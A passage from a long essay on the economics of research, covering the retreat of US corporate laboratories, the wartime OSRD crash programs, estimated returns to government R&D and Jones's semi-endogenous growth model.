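Edgerton's main warning is that historians have studied only some of the inventions that later succeeded. Successes such as nylon, which came from a laboratory, and the photocopier, which came from an individual, cannot show how reliably laboratories or individuals invent unless failures are counted too. After nylon, DuPont spent heavily on finding new products through its own research, and at the end of the 1960s it declared the program an expensive failure. This counts against Schumpeter, because DuPont had made research a regular activity without being able to make it succeed regularly.

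### The retreat from corporate science

In the late 1960s Bell Labs had 15,000 employees, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. From the 1980s, many large American companies closed their laboratories, shrank them or gave them more commercial work. AT&T gave up Bell Labs in 1996, and DuPont closed its central research laboratory in 2016.

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, studied 4,068 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. Publications per company fell by about 20 percent a decade, and by more than 30 percent in the most influential journals. Part of the decline came from new companies that published little, but companies with established research programs also cut back. Meanwhile, patenting by large companies increased.

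As companies published less science, research also fell as a share of their research and development, from 28 percent in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009, according to national surveys. These figures suggest that companies were doing less science, though Arora and colleagues cannot rule out that they merely stopped publishing it. Investors also came to value companies' scientific publications less, while the value they placed on patents held steady. New patents relied on science as much as before, so science remained useful, but companies benefited less from doing it themselves.

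One reason is that companies could get inventions elsewhere more easily. After 1980, American universities could own patents on federally funded research, and venture capitalists financed start-ups to develop it. In a survey covering 2007 to 2009, 49 percent of innovating companies said their most important new product had come from outside. Companies had also seen competitors profit from their research. Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built the first personal computer with a graphical interface, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from the idea.

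Universities now do the research, start-ups turn promising findings into inventions, and large companies develop and sell the products. Arora and colleagues argued in 2019 that this division of labor slowed the conversion of science into products, at least for a time. University researchers are rewarded more for insight than for solving specific practical problems, and start-ups rarely have the money or the range of specialists that DuPont put into nylon. Growth in American output per hour fits the rise and fall of the corporate laboratory fairly well. It averaged 1.79 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014.

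The slowdown began around 1970, about a decade before the retreat from science, so the retreat may have prolonged the slowdown but cannot have started it. Three long averages are also weak evidence for this argument, because much else changed between these periods, including education, trade and the price of energy.

Edgerton doubts that start-ups replaced large companies as much as people often assume. Of the 23 companies that spent most on research and development in 1997, at least 15 dated from before 1914. Large companies moved only partly away from science, and much less away from development. American businesses spent nearly $90 billion on basic and applied research in 2020, almost half the national total. A few companies at the technological frontier, mainly in fields such as quantum computing and AI, still invest heavily in their own scientific research.

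## Wartime crash programs, 1940–1945

During the Second World War, the US government tried to expand research much faster than American companies had expanded their laboratories between the wars. It paid for several crash programs, research efforts that a sponsor expands as fast as possible to meet an emergency. Money was hardly a constraint, so these programs are useful for studying what else limits how fast research can grow.

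### The wartime research office

In June 1940, as France was falling to Germany, a few American science administrators asked President Franklin Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Their leader was Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee that month. It started with eight members and no precedent, because the federal government had paid for very little research outside agriculture. A year later Roosevelt made the committee part of a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as its director. OSRD also covered medicine and did more to turn findings into usable equipment.

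*Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) puts the office's budget at $6.2 million in 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. The budget grew 6.4-fold in the first year and 3.6-fold in the second, or 23-fold overall, doubling about every five months on average.

The first increase looks especially large because the committee had only just opened in 1940, but the later budgets were also large by peacetime standards. In *Science, The Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the president reissued by the US National Science Foundation (NSF 2023), Bush estimated that companies spent $240 million on research in 1940, the government $69 million, and colleges and universities $31 million. OSRD's budget for 1942–43 was more than four times what the universities had spent in 1940, and about two fifths of the national total for that year.

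OSRD's first condition for any project was that it help win the current war. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, for example, because the rockets looked like weapons for a later war. Proposals for weapons research came from OSRD's own scientists, the armed forces and allied governments. A small section of specialists turned each idea into a plan with a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on these plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. In medicine, researchers proposed their own projects, panels with 221 specialists graded them, and OSRD usually followed the panels' advice.

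### Research contracts

The committee decided at its first meeting to pay universities and companies for research rather than do the work itself. A typical contract specified a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. It didn't require a finished device, since nobody could promise that one would work. Contracts often ran for only about six months, and both sides understood that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. The committee could review a project within a week, and researchers usually started work on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.

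OSRD paid the direct costs of research and added an allowance for buildings and administration. At first the allowance was 50 percent of labor costs for universities and 100 percent for companies. OSRD's accountants checked the largest contractors after the war and found that about half had received too much.

Companies objected more to the patent terms. The committee first wanted to decide who would own any inventions. Several companies refused to sign because they would have put their best people and years of know-how into work that the government might then license to their competitors. The committee gave way and let most companies patent what they invented, as long as the government could use the inventions for defense without paying royalties.

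The need for speed also influenced who got the money. The committee surveyed universities' staff and facilities in the summer of 1940, and it preferred contractors that needed the fewest new people and buildings. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 23 percent of OSRD's research spending, and the top ten universities together received more than 60 percent.

### Rival approaches and early factories

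When nobody knew which approach to a problem would work, OSRD often paid for several at once. Suppose each of five methods independently has a 30 percent chance of working in time. A sponsor who backs all five has an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵), though most of the money still goes to methods that fail. In peacetime, it is usually cheaper to try one method at a time and stop at the first success, but in a war the delay may do more harm than the money spent on failures.

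OSRD also tried to shorten the time between a working prototype and its use in battle. One of its offices found manufacturers to make a first batch for testing, anything from a single radar set to thousands of rockets. Scientists went to the front with new equipment because soldiers who tested it on their own often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. In the most urgent cases, factory construction began before the research was finished.

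### Radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb

Radar locates ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting the reflections. The physics was well known by 1940, but nobody in the United States could generate very short waves with enough power. British scientists had solved this problem with the cavity magnetron, and they brought one to the United States that autumn. MIT started the Radiation Laboratory in November as a central laboratory for radar, and by January its researchers were testing radar sets from the university's roofs.

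According to the American Institute of Physics, the laboratory grew from 30 physicists in 1940 to almost 3,900 people by late 1945. The second figure seems to include all staff, so the number of physicists grew by less. For the first two years the staff worked mainly on the basic technology, and from 1943 they did more engineering and helped manufacturers with production. The laboratory created more than 100 radar systems and designed almost half of the radar used during the war.

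Penicillin also began with earlier research. Alexander Fleming found in 1929 that a mold produced a substance that stopped bacteria growing. A team at Oxford purified it in 1939 but could not make enough to test on people, so one of its leaders, Howard Florey, went to the United States for help in 1941. OSRD put its research effort into making penicillin synthetically, which Bush expected to be cheaper and easier on a large scale. Nine companies, two universities and the US Department of Agriculture worked on the problem but had not solved it when the program ended.

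The mold was the better source of penicillin. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, worked to increase its yield, and companies such as Merck and Pfizer developed ways to mass-produce the drug, mostly at their own expense. OSRD passed technical information between them and organized the clinical tests. Monthly output rose from 425 million units in June 1943 to 117.5 billion a year later and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. A patient needed about a million units, so monthly output was enough to treat about 425 patients at first and about 650,000 at the end. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than a dollar.

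The atomic bomb was possible because German chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938. American research on fission still cost only a few hundred thousand dollars a year in 1941. It expanded after Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush in October to go ahead, and again after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December.

An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. By May 1942 OSRD was supporting three ways of separating uranium-235 and two ways of making plutonium. Nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale, so the scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five. A team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, but that reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. OSRD dropped two of the five methods in 1943, and that May it transferred the work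 to the army's Manhattan Project.

OSRD's atomic contracts totaled about $19 million. The Manhattan Project was far larger. Its contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, less than two years after the project began, and most of them were building or running plants rather than doing research. The first test took place on July 16, 1945.

### The supply of scientists

Money, buildings and staff for war research grew many times over within two or three years, but the number of experienced scientists could not. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD projects had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. Adding every remaining top physicist would have increased the number involved by only 28 percent, while OSRD's budget grew 3.6-fold between that fiscal year and the next.

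Some of these physicists may have worked on war projects only part-time in 1941, so their hours could have increased by more than their numbers. But most of OSRD's additional staff must have been students, recent graduates, engineers and people from other fields. A Harvard laboratory that developed ways to jam enemy radar grew from about 100 people in 1942 to 800 at its peak, and retrained biologists and chemists as radar technicians.

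OSRD also had to rely mostly on existing basic science. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, recalled that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". One exception was the Chicago reactor, which was a scientific achievement as well as a step toward a weapon. But when OSRD had to look for something new, it produced much less in time for the war. In its search for malaria drugs, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but the best new drug, chloroquine, came too late. The army instead relied on atabrine, a German drug sold before the war, after researchers settled doubts about its safety and dose.

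While OSRD was using the existing scientists, the armed forces were taking the students who would have joined them. All physically fit graduate students in science went into uniform, except those in war research. Bush estimated in 1945 that the war had cost the country about 150,000 bachelor's degrees in science and technology. He also cited an estimate that by 1955 the country would be short of about 17,000 people with advanced degrees who could do original research. That shortage was about five times the number of doctorates that American universities awarded in all subjects in 1940. Even a student who finished high school in 1945 would not be ready for research until 1951.

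Time magazine reported the loss as 167,000 potential scientists and doctors. This is the sum of Bush's two figures, so it probably counts some people twice. Many people with a bachelor's degree in science also never do research. Bush's figures were projections, and he used them to argue for government scholarships.

War research also provided some training. The Radiation Laboratory employed hundreds of recent graduates and doctoral students, several of whom later won Nobel prizes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which took over many of its methods and some of its people in the 1950s, reports that the Radiation Laboratory closed on December 31, 1945, and that most of the staff returned to universities. The war had moved existing researchers into war research much faster than new ones could have been trained, and most of them moved back afterwards.

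### Productivity in wartime factories

In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), the economic historian Alexander Field estimates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. He disagrees with the many economists who have thought that the war made American industry more productive, partly through military research and partly because factories learned to mass-produce weapons.

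The capital stock, including government-owned factories, grew by 6.75 percent a year. Field gives capital a weight of 0.3, so this should have added about 2 percentage points to annual output growth, but output per hour of work hardly grew.

Field's main explanation is that factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and then switch back. Managers also hoarded scarce materials and had to stop production when parts ran out. Workers got better at making each weapon, but most of what they learned was useful only for that weapon, which the country soon stopped making.

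Falling production costs can mislead, as wartime bombers show. Each B-24 cost less to build as factories made more of them, and so did each B-29, its successor. But a B-29 cost about three times as much on average, so whether factories became more productive over the whole period depends on whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s. The B-29 could fly farther and carry more, but only the government bought it, so there was no market price for comparing their value.

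This problem makes any estimate for the war years uncertain. In *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) calculates that manufacturing productivity fell 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, but he puts more weight on comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories were mostly making civilian goods. Only about 5 percent of the war's defense spending had occurred by the end of 1941. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced that productivity fell. Field's conclusion does not depend entirely on the fall, because skills in making weapons would have been of little use after the war anyway. In *The Impact of the Second World War on U.S. Productivity Growth*, Field (2008) found that productivity in the private nonfarm economy grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after.

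These results are strong evidence against a quick economic return from the war effort as a whole, but a much weaker test of the research, which was a small part of that effort. Better radar could not make a tank factory more efficient, and if wartime research had civilian benefits, many would have come after 1948.

### Local patenting after the war

Patents provide evidence on the longer run. At the wartime peak, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent years. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) collected OSRD's contracts and patents and followed the same places until 1970. They divided American patents into clusters, each pairing a county with a field of technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard are.

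For each cluster they calculated S, the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research. They then estimated

ln P(c, t) = β(t) × ln S(c) + a(c) + d(t) + error,

where P(c, t) is the number of patents that cluster c produced in year t. The term a(c) allows for permanent differences between clusters, and d(t) for changes that affected all of them in a given year. What remains is β(t), which measures how much more patenting had grown by year t in clusters with a larger OSRD share. If OSRD had simply chosen places that were already growing faster, β(t) would have been rising before the war.

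Gross and Sampat found that clusters with larger and smaller OSRD shares had similar patent trends until 1940. Those with larger shares produced many more patents during the war, fell back when it ended, and began to pull ahead in the 1950s. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD research. In Middlesex County, patents in communications rose nearly 30-fold during the war, returned almost to their prewar level, and by 1965 had risen to more than ten times that level.

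Few of the additional patents cited OSRD inventions or came from companies that had worked for OSRD. Later government funding often went to the same places, but it does not explain the growth either, since clusters that received little of it grew similarly. Gross and Sampat attribute the growth to new companies and to companies that moved in to be near others in the same field. The effect came entirely from counties that had been in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s, so OSRD's money seems to have had lasting effects only where there were already many inventors.

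OSRD did not choose its contractors at random. It may have picked places that were already about to benefit from the postwar boom in electronics, and similar trends before 1940 cannot rule this out. The choice of fields is a particular concern because the results came mainly from electrical and electronic technology. Gross and Sampat reply that OSRD chose projects for their immediate military use, and that its research had itself advanced many of these technologies.

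Even if OSRD caused the gap between the clusters, a local gain is not necessarily a national one, as with the American college towns. Suppose two counties each produced 100 patents a year before the war, and only one received OSRD contracts. If that county later produces 144 patents a year and the other still produces 100, the country has gained 44. If inventors instead move from the second county to the first, so that the first produces 118 and the second 82, the country has gained nothing. The first county produces 44 percent more than the second in both cases, so comparing them cannot distinguish a national gain from a move. Patenting in the clusters with the least OSRD research did decline after the war, which suggests that some invention moved.

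Gross and Sampat therefore also compared American patenting with patenting in Britain and France. In the technologies with the most OSRD research, American patenting was more than 40 percent higher after the war relative to those countries. This is better evidence of a national effect, but the effect is on which technologies Americans worked on. Some of the inventors who entered electronics would otherwise have invented something else.

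### Limits of the wartime example

Gross and Sampat point out that OSRD worked under unusually good conditions. Its leaders had more than a year to prepare before the United States entered the war, and the American economy was working at full capacity, without the strain that Britain and Germany were under. The scientific community was small enough for Bush and his colleagues to know whom to ask. The armed forces could say what they needed, buy it and order people to use it. Politicians often call for a new Manhattan Project when they want to solve a problem quickly, but a similar program would probably do less about climate change, for example, where millions of people and companies would have to adopt the new technology.

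OSRD increased research on radar and the bomb largely by taking physicists away from other subjects, so we cannot infer from its experience how much faster technology would advance if the total number of good researchers suddenly multiplied. Its experience does suggest that something other than researchers would soon become scarce. The first atomic test came 31 months after the first reactor, and much of that time went into building plants and waiting for them to produce enough uranium and plutonium.

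## Government research budgets and their measured return since 1945

After the Second World War, the US government kept paying for research on a scale it had never attempted in peacetime, and other governments followed. Statisticians began to count research as a sector of the economy, and economists tried to measure how much growth it produced. Most have found a very high return. But the best-known calculation assumes that research causes growth, so it cannot show what share of growth comes from research.

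### Bush's case for basic research

In November 1944, Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush how the government could support research after the war. In his reply of July 1945, Bush argued that new products, industries and jobs require a continuous supply of new knowledge about nature. He thought that only basic research, which seeks understanding without a particular use in view, could provide this knowledge, and that industry would then turn it into products.

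Bush wanted a new agency with stable funding that would pay universities and institutes for research, leave them in control of it and run no laboratories of its own. Five years later, Congress created the National Science Foundation roughly along these lines, but let the president choose the director.

The political scientist Donald Stokes objected to this picture. In *Completing the Bush Model*, he explains that readers took from Bush a sharp division between understanding nature and solving practical problems, along with the claim that basic research sets the pace of technology. Louis Pasteur did both kinds of work at once, and so did Irving Langmuir when he studied why General Electric's lamps turned black. The economist Richard Nelson found the same mixture of motives at Bell Labs when he studied the transistor, as Rosenberg and Stern (2012) describe in *Why Was Rate and Direction So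 Important?* Bush's picture also has no place for techniques that worked long before anyone could explain them, such as the blast furnace.

### What counts as research

The standard definition of research and development (R&D) comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It appears in the Frascati Manual, a guide for national statisticians first adopted in 1963. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) quotes the American version, which covers "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for it.

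The definition of research and development has three parts: basic research, applied research with a practical aim, and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) puts development at 63 percent of recent American spending, applied research at 20 percent, and basic research at 17 percent. Because development is included, most of the engineering that turned Carothers's fiber into nylon would count as research and development today. The figures would usually leave out a machinist who finds a quicker way to do her job or a customer who modifies a product at home.

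China spent $1.03 trillion on research and development in 2024 and the United States $1.01 trillion, according to ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026). These figures adjust for price differences between countries; at market exchange rates, China's total would be far smaller. The American share of world spending fell from 69 percent in 1960 to below 30 percent in 2023, which implies a world total of more than $3 trillion. Asia Times reports that Chinese spending has grown by more than 14 percent a year since 2004, doubling about every five years.

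Counts of researchers are less up to date. UNESCO estimated that the world had about 8.9 million full-time equivalent researchers in 2018, including about 1.9 million in China and 1.4 million in the United States.

Businesses now pay for or carry out most research, accounting for 73 percent of research spending in OECD member countries in 2024, up from 67 percent in 2010 (OECD, 2026). In the United States during the 1960s, the government spent about 2 percent of GDP on research and business spent about 1 percent. Those shares have since reversed, and the total is now somewhat above 3 percent, according to *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* (Pethokoukis, 2025).

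### Solow's residual

In 1957 Robert Solow estimated how much of the growth in American output per hour came from giving workers more capital. For each year from 1909 to 1949, he subtracted capital's contribution from the growth in output per hour. The remainder, or residual, is growth in total factor productivity. Output per hour rose over the period from about 62 cents to $1.27 in constant dollars. The accumulated residuals multiplied output per hour by 1.81, so without them it would have reached only about 70 cents. Additional capital therefore accounted for about 8 cents of the 65-cent increase, and the residual accounted for the other 57 cents, or seven eighths.

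Solow called the residual "technical change", but Rosenberg and Stern point out that he used the term for any kind of shift in the relation between inputs and output. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large residual a year earlier, called it "a measure of our ignorance". He thought it reflected education, more intense work and badly measured capital as well as technology. Company laboratories were also too small in the early part of Solow's period to explain much of the residual.

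The residual can also leave out some of the effect of research. If a company patents a better loom and charges more for it, statisticians may record the improvement as additional capital, whereas the same idea raises the residual if it spreads for free.

### The value of a year's research

Earlier economists often traced individual inventions and found high returns. Zvi Griliches, for instance, estimated in 1958 that hybrid corn had returned $7 for every dollar of research. But people who study inventions usually choose successful ones. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) and Lawrence Summers instead compare all research spending, including spending on failures, with the growth of the whole economy.

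Suppose a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves one year's research spending, but from then on it reaches every level of income a year late. If research is what makes income grow, the ratio of the benefits of a year's research to its cost is

(g / r) / (x / y),

where g is the growth rate of income per person, r the discount rate, and x/y the share of GDP spent on research. Jones and Summers use long-run American averages of 1.8 percent for g and 2.7 percent for x/y, and a discount rate of 5 percent. A permanent gain of 1.8 percent is then worth 36 percent of a year's output today (0.018/0.05), and 36 divided by 2.7 is 13.3. Each dollar of research brings $13.30 in benefits, equivalent to a return of 67 percent a year.

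The United States spent about 3.5 percent of its GDP of roughly $29 trillion on research in 2024. With that share and the same growth rate, the benefit is $10.30 per dollar and the return is 51 percent.

Jones and Summers consider several reasons why their first figure might be too high. Research takes time to pay off, by estimates about three years for product development and 20 for academic science. Many inventions are also useful only once companies have bought new equipment, which costs more than the research. The table shows how much such corrections change the figure. The last row combines the full cost of new capital with the assumption that half of growth would have happened anyway.

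| Assumption | Benefit per dollar | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run averages, no corrections | $13.30 | 67% |
| Research spending at its 2024 share of GDP | $10.30 | 51% |
| Benefits begin after 10 years | $8.10 | 16% |
| Benefits begin after 20 years | $4.90 | 11% |
| Cost of all new capital per worker included | $4.00 | 20% |
| Same, with half of growth needing no investment | $2.00 | 10% |

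Other corrections raise the return. Official statistics probably understate growth because they miss some improvements in quality, and GDP leaves out most of the value of living longer. Jones and Summers conservatively estimate the return at about $5 per dollar spent.

The result depends most on the assumption that income would stop growing without the research and investment being counted. If research causes a share s of growth, the benefit is multiplied by s. At the 2024 level of spending, research would break even if it caused a tenth of growth, or about a quarter counting the cost of new capital. Because research spending is small relative to the whole economy, its return can be high even if most growth comes from elsewhere.

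The calculation also gives an average return, which may differ from the return on additional spending because new researchers may duplicate existing work and ideas may be getting harder to find. Jones and Summers estimate that an additional dollar would return between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how much past discoveries help with later ones, but these figures again attribute all growth to research.

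### Changes in US research budgets

Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that an economy-wide average cannot separate government research from private research. Comparing government research budgets with later growth does not isolate their effect either, because Congress may spend more on research when the economy is doing well, or cut it in a crisis.

To find out why research budgets changed, Fieldhouse and Mertens went through the research appropriations of five agencies from 1947 to 2019 and found 257 large increases or cuts. They used presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to identify the reasons. They set aside 46 changes made in response to recessions, inflation or energy shocks. The rest were made for other reasons, such as catching up with the Soviet Union in space or finding a cure for cancer. They then estimated how productivity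 developed over the 15 years after these changes, allowing for its earlier trend, private research and stock prices.

One study measured government research as a capital stock, meaning past spending minus an allowance for knowledge that has become obsolete. When higher nondefense budgets raised this stock by 1 percent, total factor productivity in business hardly changed for several years, then gradually rose by about 0.2 percent. The number of researchers increased earlier, after three to eight years, and economically valuable patents also increased before productivity did. One would expect this order if the spending raised productivity through research.

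Some of the gain came from roads, schools and other public works that expanded at the same time. Excluding their estimated effect, a 1 percent increase in government research capital raised productivity by about 0.11 percent. Since that capital is worth about 6 percent of GDP, the increase costs 0.06 percent of GDP and adds 0.11 percent to output every year while it lasts, a return of about 180 percent. Across Fieldhouse and Mertens's main estimates, returns range from 140 to 210 percent. They conclude that nondefense government research produced about a fifth of the growth in business productivity after the war. Slower growth in government research would also explain a fifth to a quarter of the productivity slowdown after the 1960s.

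Researchers could not determine even whether defense research helped or hurt productivity. Much of that research goes into developing particular weapons, and secrecy limits what other companies can learn from it. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear.

The nondefense estimates are fairly stable, but their precision depends heavily on the large budget changes of the late 1950s and early 1960s. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out those years, the effect is sometimes no longer statistically significant. When they leave out only NASA's budget, the estimate stays about the same but becomes less precise.

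### The moon program

NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, and at the peak more than 400,000 people worked for the agency and its contractors. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) studies how this spending affected American manufacturing.

NASA gave contracts to companies that were already good at the relevant technologies, and those companies might have grown anyway. To account for this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies a space program needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to identify which industries in which counties were already well prepared for a space race. They compared the growth of these industries with that of others between 1947 and 1992.

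The well-prepared industries grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to the others, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with both researchers. But neither they nor other industries nearby became noticeably more productive. A dollar of NASA spending added only about 30 cents to output. The 2023 draft put this figure at $1.60, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to the method. The draft also found no productivity gains in neighboring firms. Kantor's explanation is that the moon program mostly combined and accelerated existing ideas.

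Fieldhouse and Mertens, by contrast, found that increases in NASA's budget alone raised national productivity about as much as other nondefense research did. Both results could be right, because Kantor and Whalley compared places and industries and so would miss any benefit that reached all of them equally, such as better computers. They also left out research in universities and NASA's own centers, and everything outside manufacturing. Fieldhouse and Mertens can detect a national benefit, but they have more trouble ruling out other causes because they follow only one national economy.

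### Learning by doing and improvements by users

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. At that rate, the hundredth plane takes 23 percent as much labor as the first. Economists call such gains learning by doing. At Horndal, a Swedish ironworks, output per hour rose about 2 percent a year for 15 years with no significant new investment.

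Learning on a single product slows down because each doubling of cumulative output takes more units than the last. But in an economy whose output grows 5 percent a year, cumulative output eventually doubles about every 14 years. If each doubling cut costs by 20 percent, costs would fall about 1.6 percent a year, close to the rate of frontier growth. Practice could therefore explain a great deal of growth, provided experience remained useful as products changed. Much of what American workers had learned by building weapons did not remain useful after the war.

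Users also invent. Eric von Hippel found in 1976 that users had developed about 80 percent of the important innovations he studied in scientific instruments. Robin Hanson extends this to the whole economy, crediting most small gains to "hands-on builders and users". He argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that things improve more the more people use them. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a large improvement in one helps the whole machine only a little. Growth would then depend on huge numbers of small improvements, most of which don't appear in any research budget. Hanson's article includes no count of improvements by source.

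Jones and Summers reply that learning usually starts after somebody has paid to design a new product, and that a user's idea usually needs further development before it is worth much. They would count such gains as late returns on the original investment. Horndal is a problem for this reply, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how common such cases are.

### Does public money displace private research?

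The biochemist Terence Kealey accepts that research matters but denies that governments need to fund it. In *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), he argued that public funding displaces more private research than it pays for. He pointed out that Britain and the United States had become the richest countries before their governments spent much on science.

The long-run American figures partly fit his argument. Business research grew as a share of GDP while government research shrank, and frontier growth was no faster after 1945 than before. But productivity growth also slowed, from 1.98 percent a year in 1947–69 to 0.87 percent in 2010–21, as one would expect if government research had been especially useful. Too many other things changed over these decades to tell from the trends whether he is right.

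Fieldhouse and Mertens provide a better test. After an unexpected increase in nondefense research, private research capital rose by up to 20 cents for each additional federal dollar, whereas Kealey's theory predicts a fall of more than a dollar. Defense research fits his theory somewhat better, because after an increase, private research capital first rose by 85 cents per dollar but later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. Since the government already paid for much of the science before these increases, the results cannot show how much companies or charities would have spent if it had never started.

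### How far the evidence separates the accounts

Private research also seems to have large benefits for other companies. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues used changes in tax incentives to estimate that private research returns 55 percent a year to society. Fieldhouse and Mertens show that, if defense research returns nothing, this figure is consistent with their own estimate and with Jones and Summers's estimate of 67 percent for all research.

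The rates agree but measure different things, so their agreement doesn't show that research explains all growth. Jones and Summers treat each year's gain as permanent, while Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that government research capital loses about 16 percent of its value every year, so much of the spending only replaces obsolete knowledge. Fieldhouse and Mertens can therefore find a return of well over 100 percent while crediting nondefense government research with only a fifth of productivity growth.

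The remaining four fifths include private research, public works, education, learning by doing and measurement error, and economists cannot yet separate their effects with much confidence. Some contributions involve both research and practice. Many of von Hippel's inventive users, for example, were scientists who built better instruments for their own research. Budget decisions let economists see what happens when research expands for reasons unrelated to the economy. It is much harder to find cases where people suddenly got more practice at making things while research stayed the same.

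## Steady growth from ever more researchers, 1990s to 2026

US research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but output per person has kept to its trend of 2 percent growth a year, as a chart from Charles Jones's 2023 lecture on *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* shows. One might expect growth to have sped up if the returns to research are as high as the estimates above suggest.

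### Romer's model and the missing acceleration

In the model that Paul Romer published in 1990, which Hanlon later applied to British engineers, the number of new ideas each year is δHA, where H is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas. The stock of ideas therefore grows at a rate of δH. If δ is constant, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. A government that permanently increased the number of researchers would permanently raise the growth rate.

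Romer chose this form partly because it made the mathematics easier. He wrote that only evidence could show whether research opportunities were running out.

Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, yet growth had not sped up. In Romer's model, a fivefold increase in researchers should have raised a growth rate of 2 percent to about 10 percent.

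### The idea production function

Jones kept Romer's account of why ideas matter but changed the equation for how people find them. In the form he now uses, the idea production function is

growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β).

- A is the level of technology (in practice, total factor productivity).
- S is research effort, the number of researchers or the number that a given research budget could hire.
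- λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate at that moment. If λ is 0.5, growth rises by only 41 percent, because some of the new researchers repeat each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, this is Romer's model again. If β is 3.1, a 10 percent improvement in technology makes each researcher about 26 percent less productive.

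The steady growth rate follows in a few steps. Write g for the growth rate of A and s for the growth rate of S. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power, so S^λ grows at the rate λs and A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. The right side of the equation therefore grows at the rate λs − βg. In steady growth g is constant, so the right side must be constant too:

λs − βg = 0, and therefore g = λs/β.

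Suppose research effort grows 4.6 percent a year, close to the American average since the 1930s, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1. Technology then grows 4.6/3.1, or about 1.5 percent a year. This growth stays steady because the 4.6 percent annual increase in researchers offsets a 4.6 percent annual fall in their productivity.

The final formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers, but not the number itself. If a country doubles its research effort overnight and then keeps it growing at 4.6 percent, technology at first grows 3 percent a year. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth slows again. A formula in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* implies that growth is halfway back to 1.5 percent after about nine years. Technology stays about 25 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been, but grows no faster. With a β of 0.2, getting halfway back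 would take more than a century, and the result would be hard to distinguish from Romer's.

Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. In the model, growth comes from research, but in the long run research effort can grow only as fast as the population, whose growth the model takes as given. The theory applies to the whole group of countries that share ideas, not to each one, so growth in Luxembourg and Singapore doesn't depend on the few researchers they have.

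### From technology to output per person

Technology growth of 1.5 percent a year produces somewhat faster growth in output per person, because a richer economy also buys more equipment. If output per person is A × k^α, where k is capital per person and α is capital's share of income, its growth rate is g plus α times the growth rate of k. When people save a constant share of income, capital per person eventually grows as fast as output per person. Calling that common rate y gives

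y = g + αy, and therefore y = g/(1 − α).

If α is one third, 1.5 percent becomes 2.25 percent, slightly above the American trend. The match is only approximate because rising education and employment also contributed to actual growth.

### Measuring research productivity

Jones's 1995 comparison covered the whole economy, so it could have hidden very different trends in individual industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues therefore also looked at particular products and companies. They divided the growth rate of a measure of technology by the research effort behind it. If β were 0, this ratio would stay constant.

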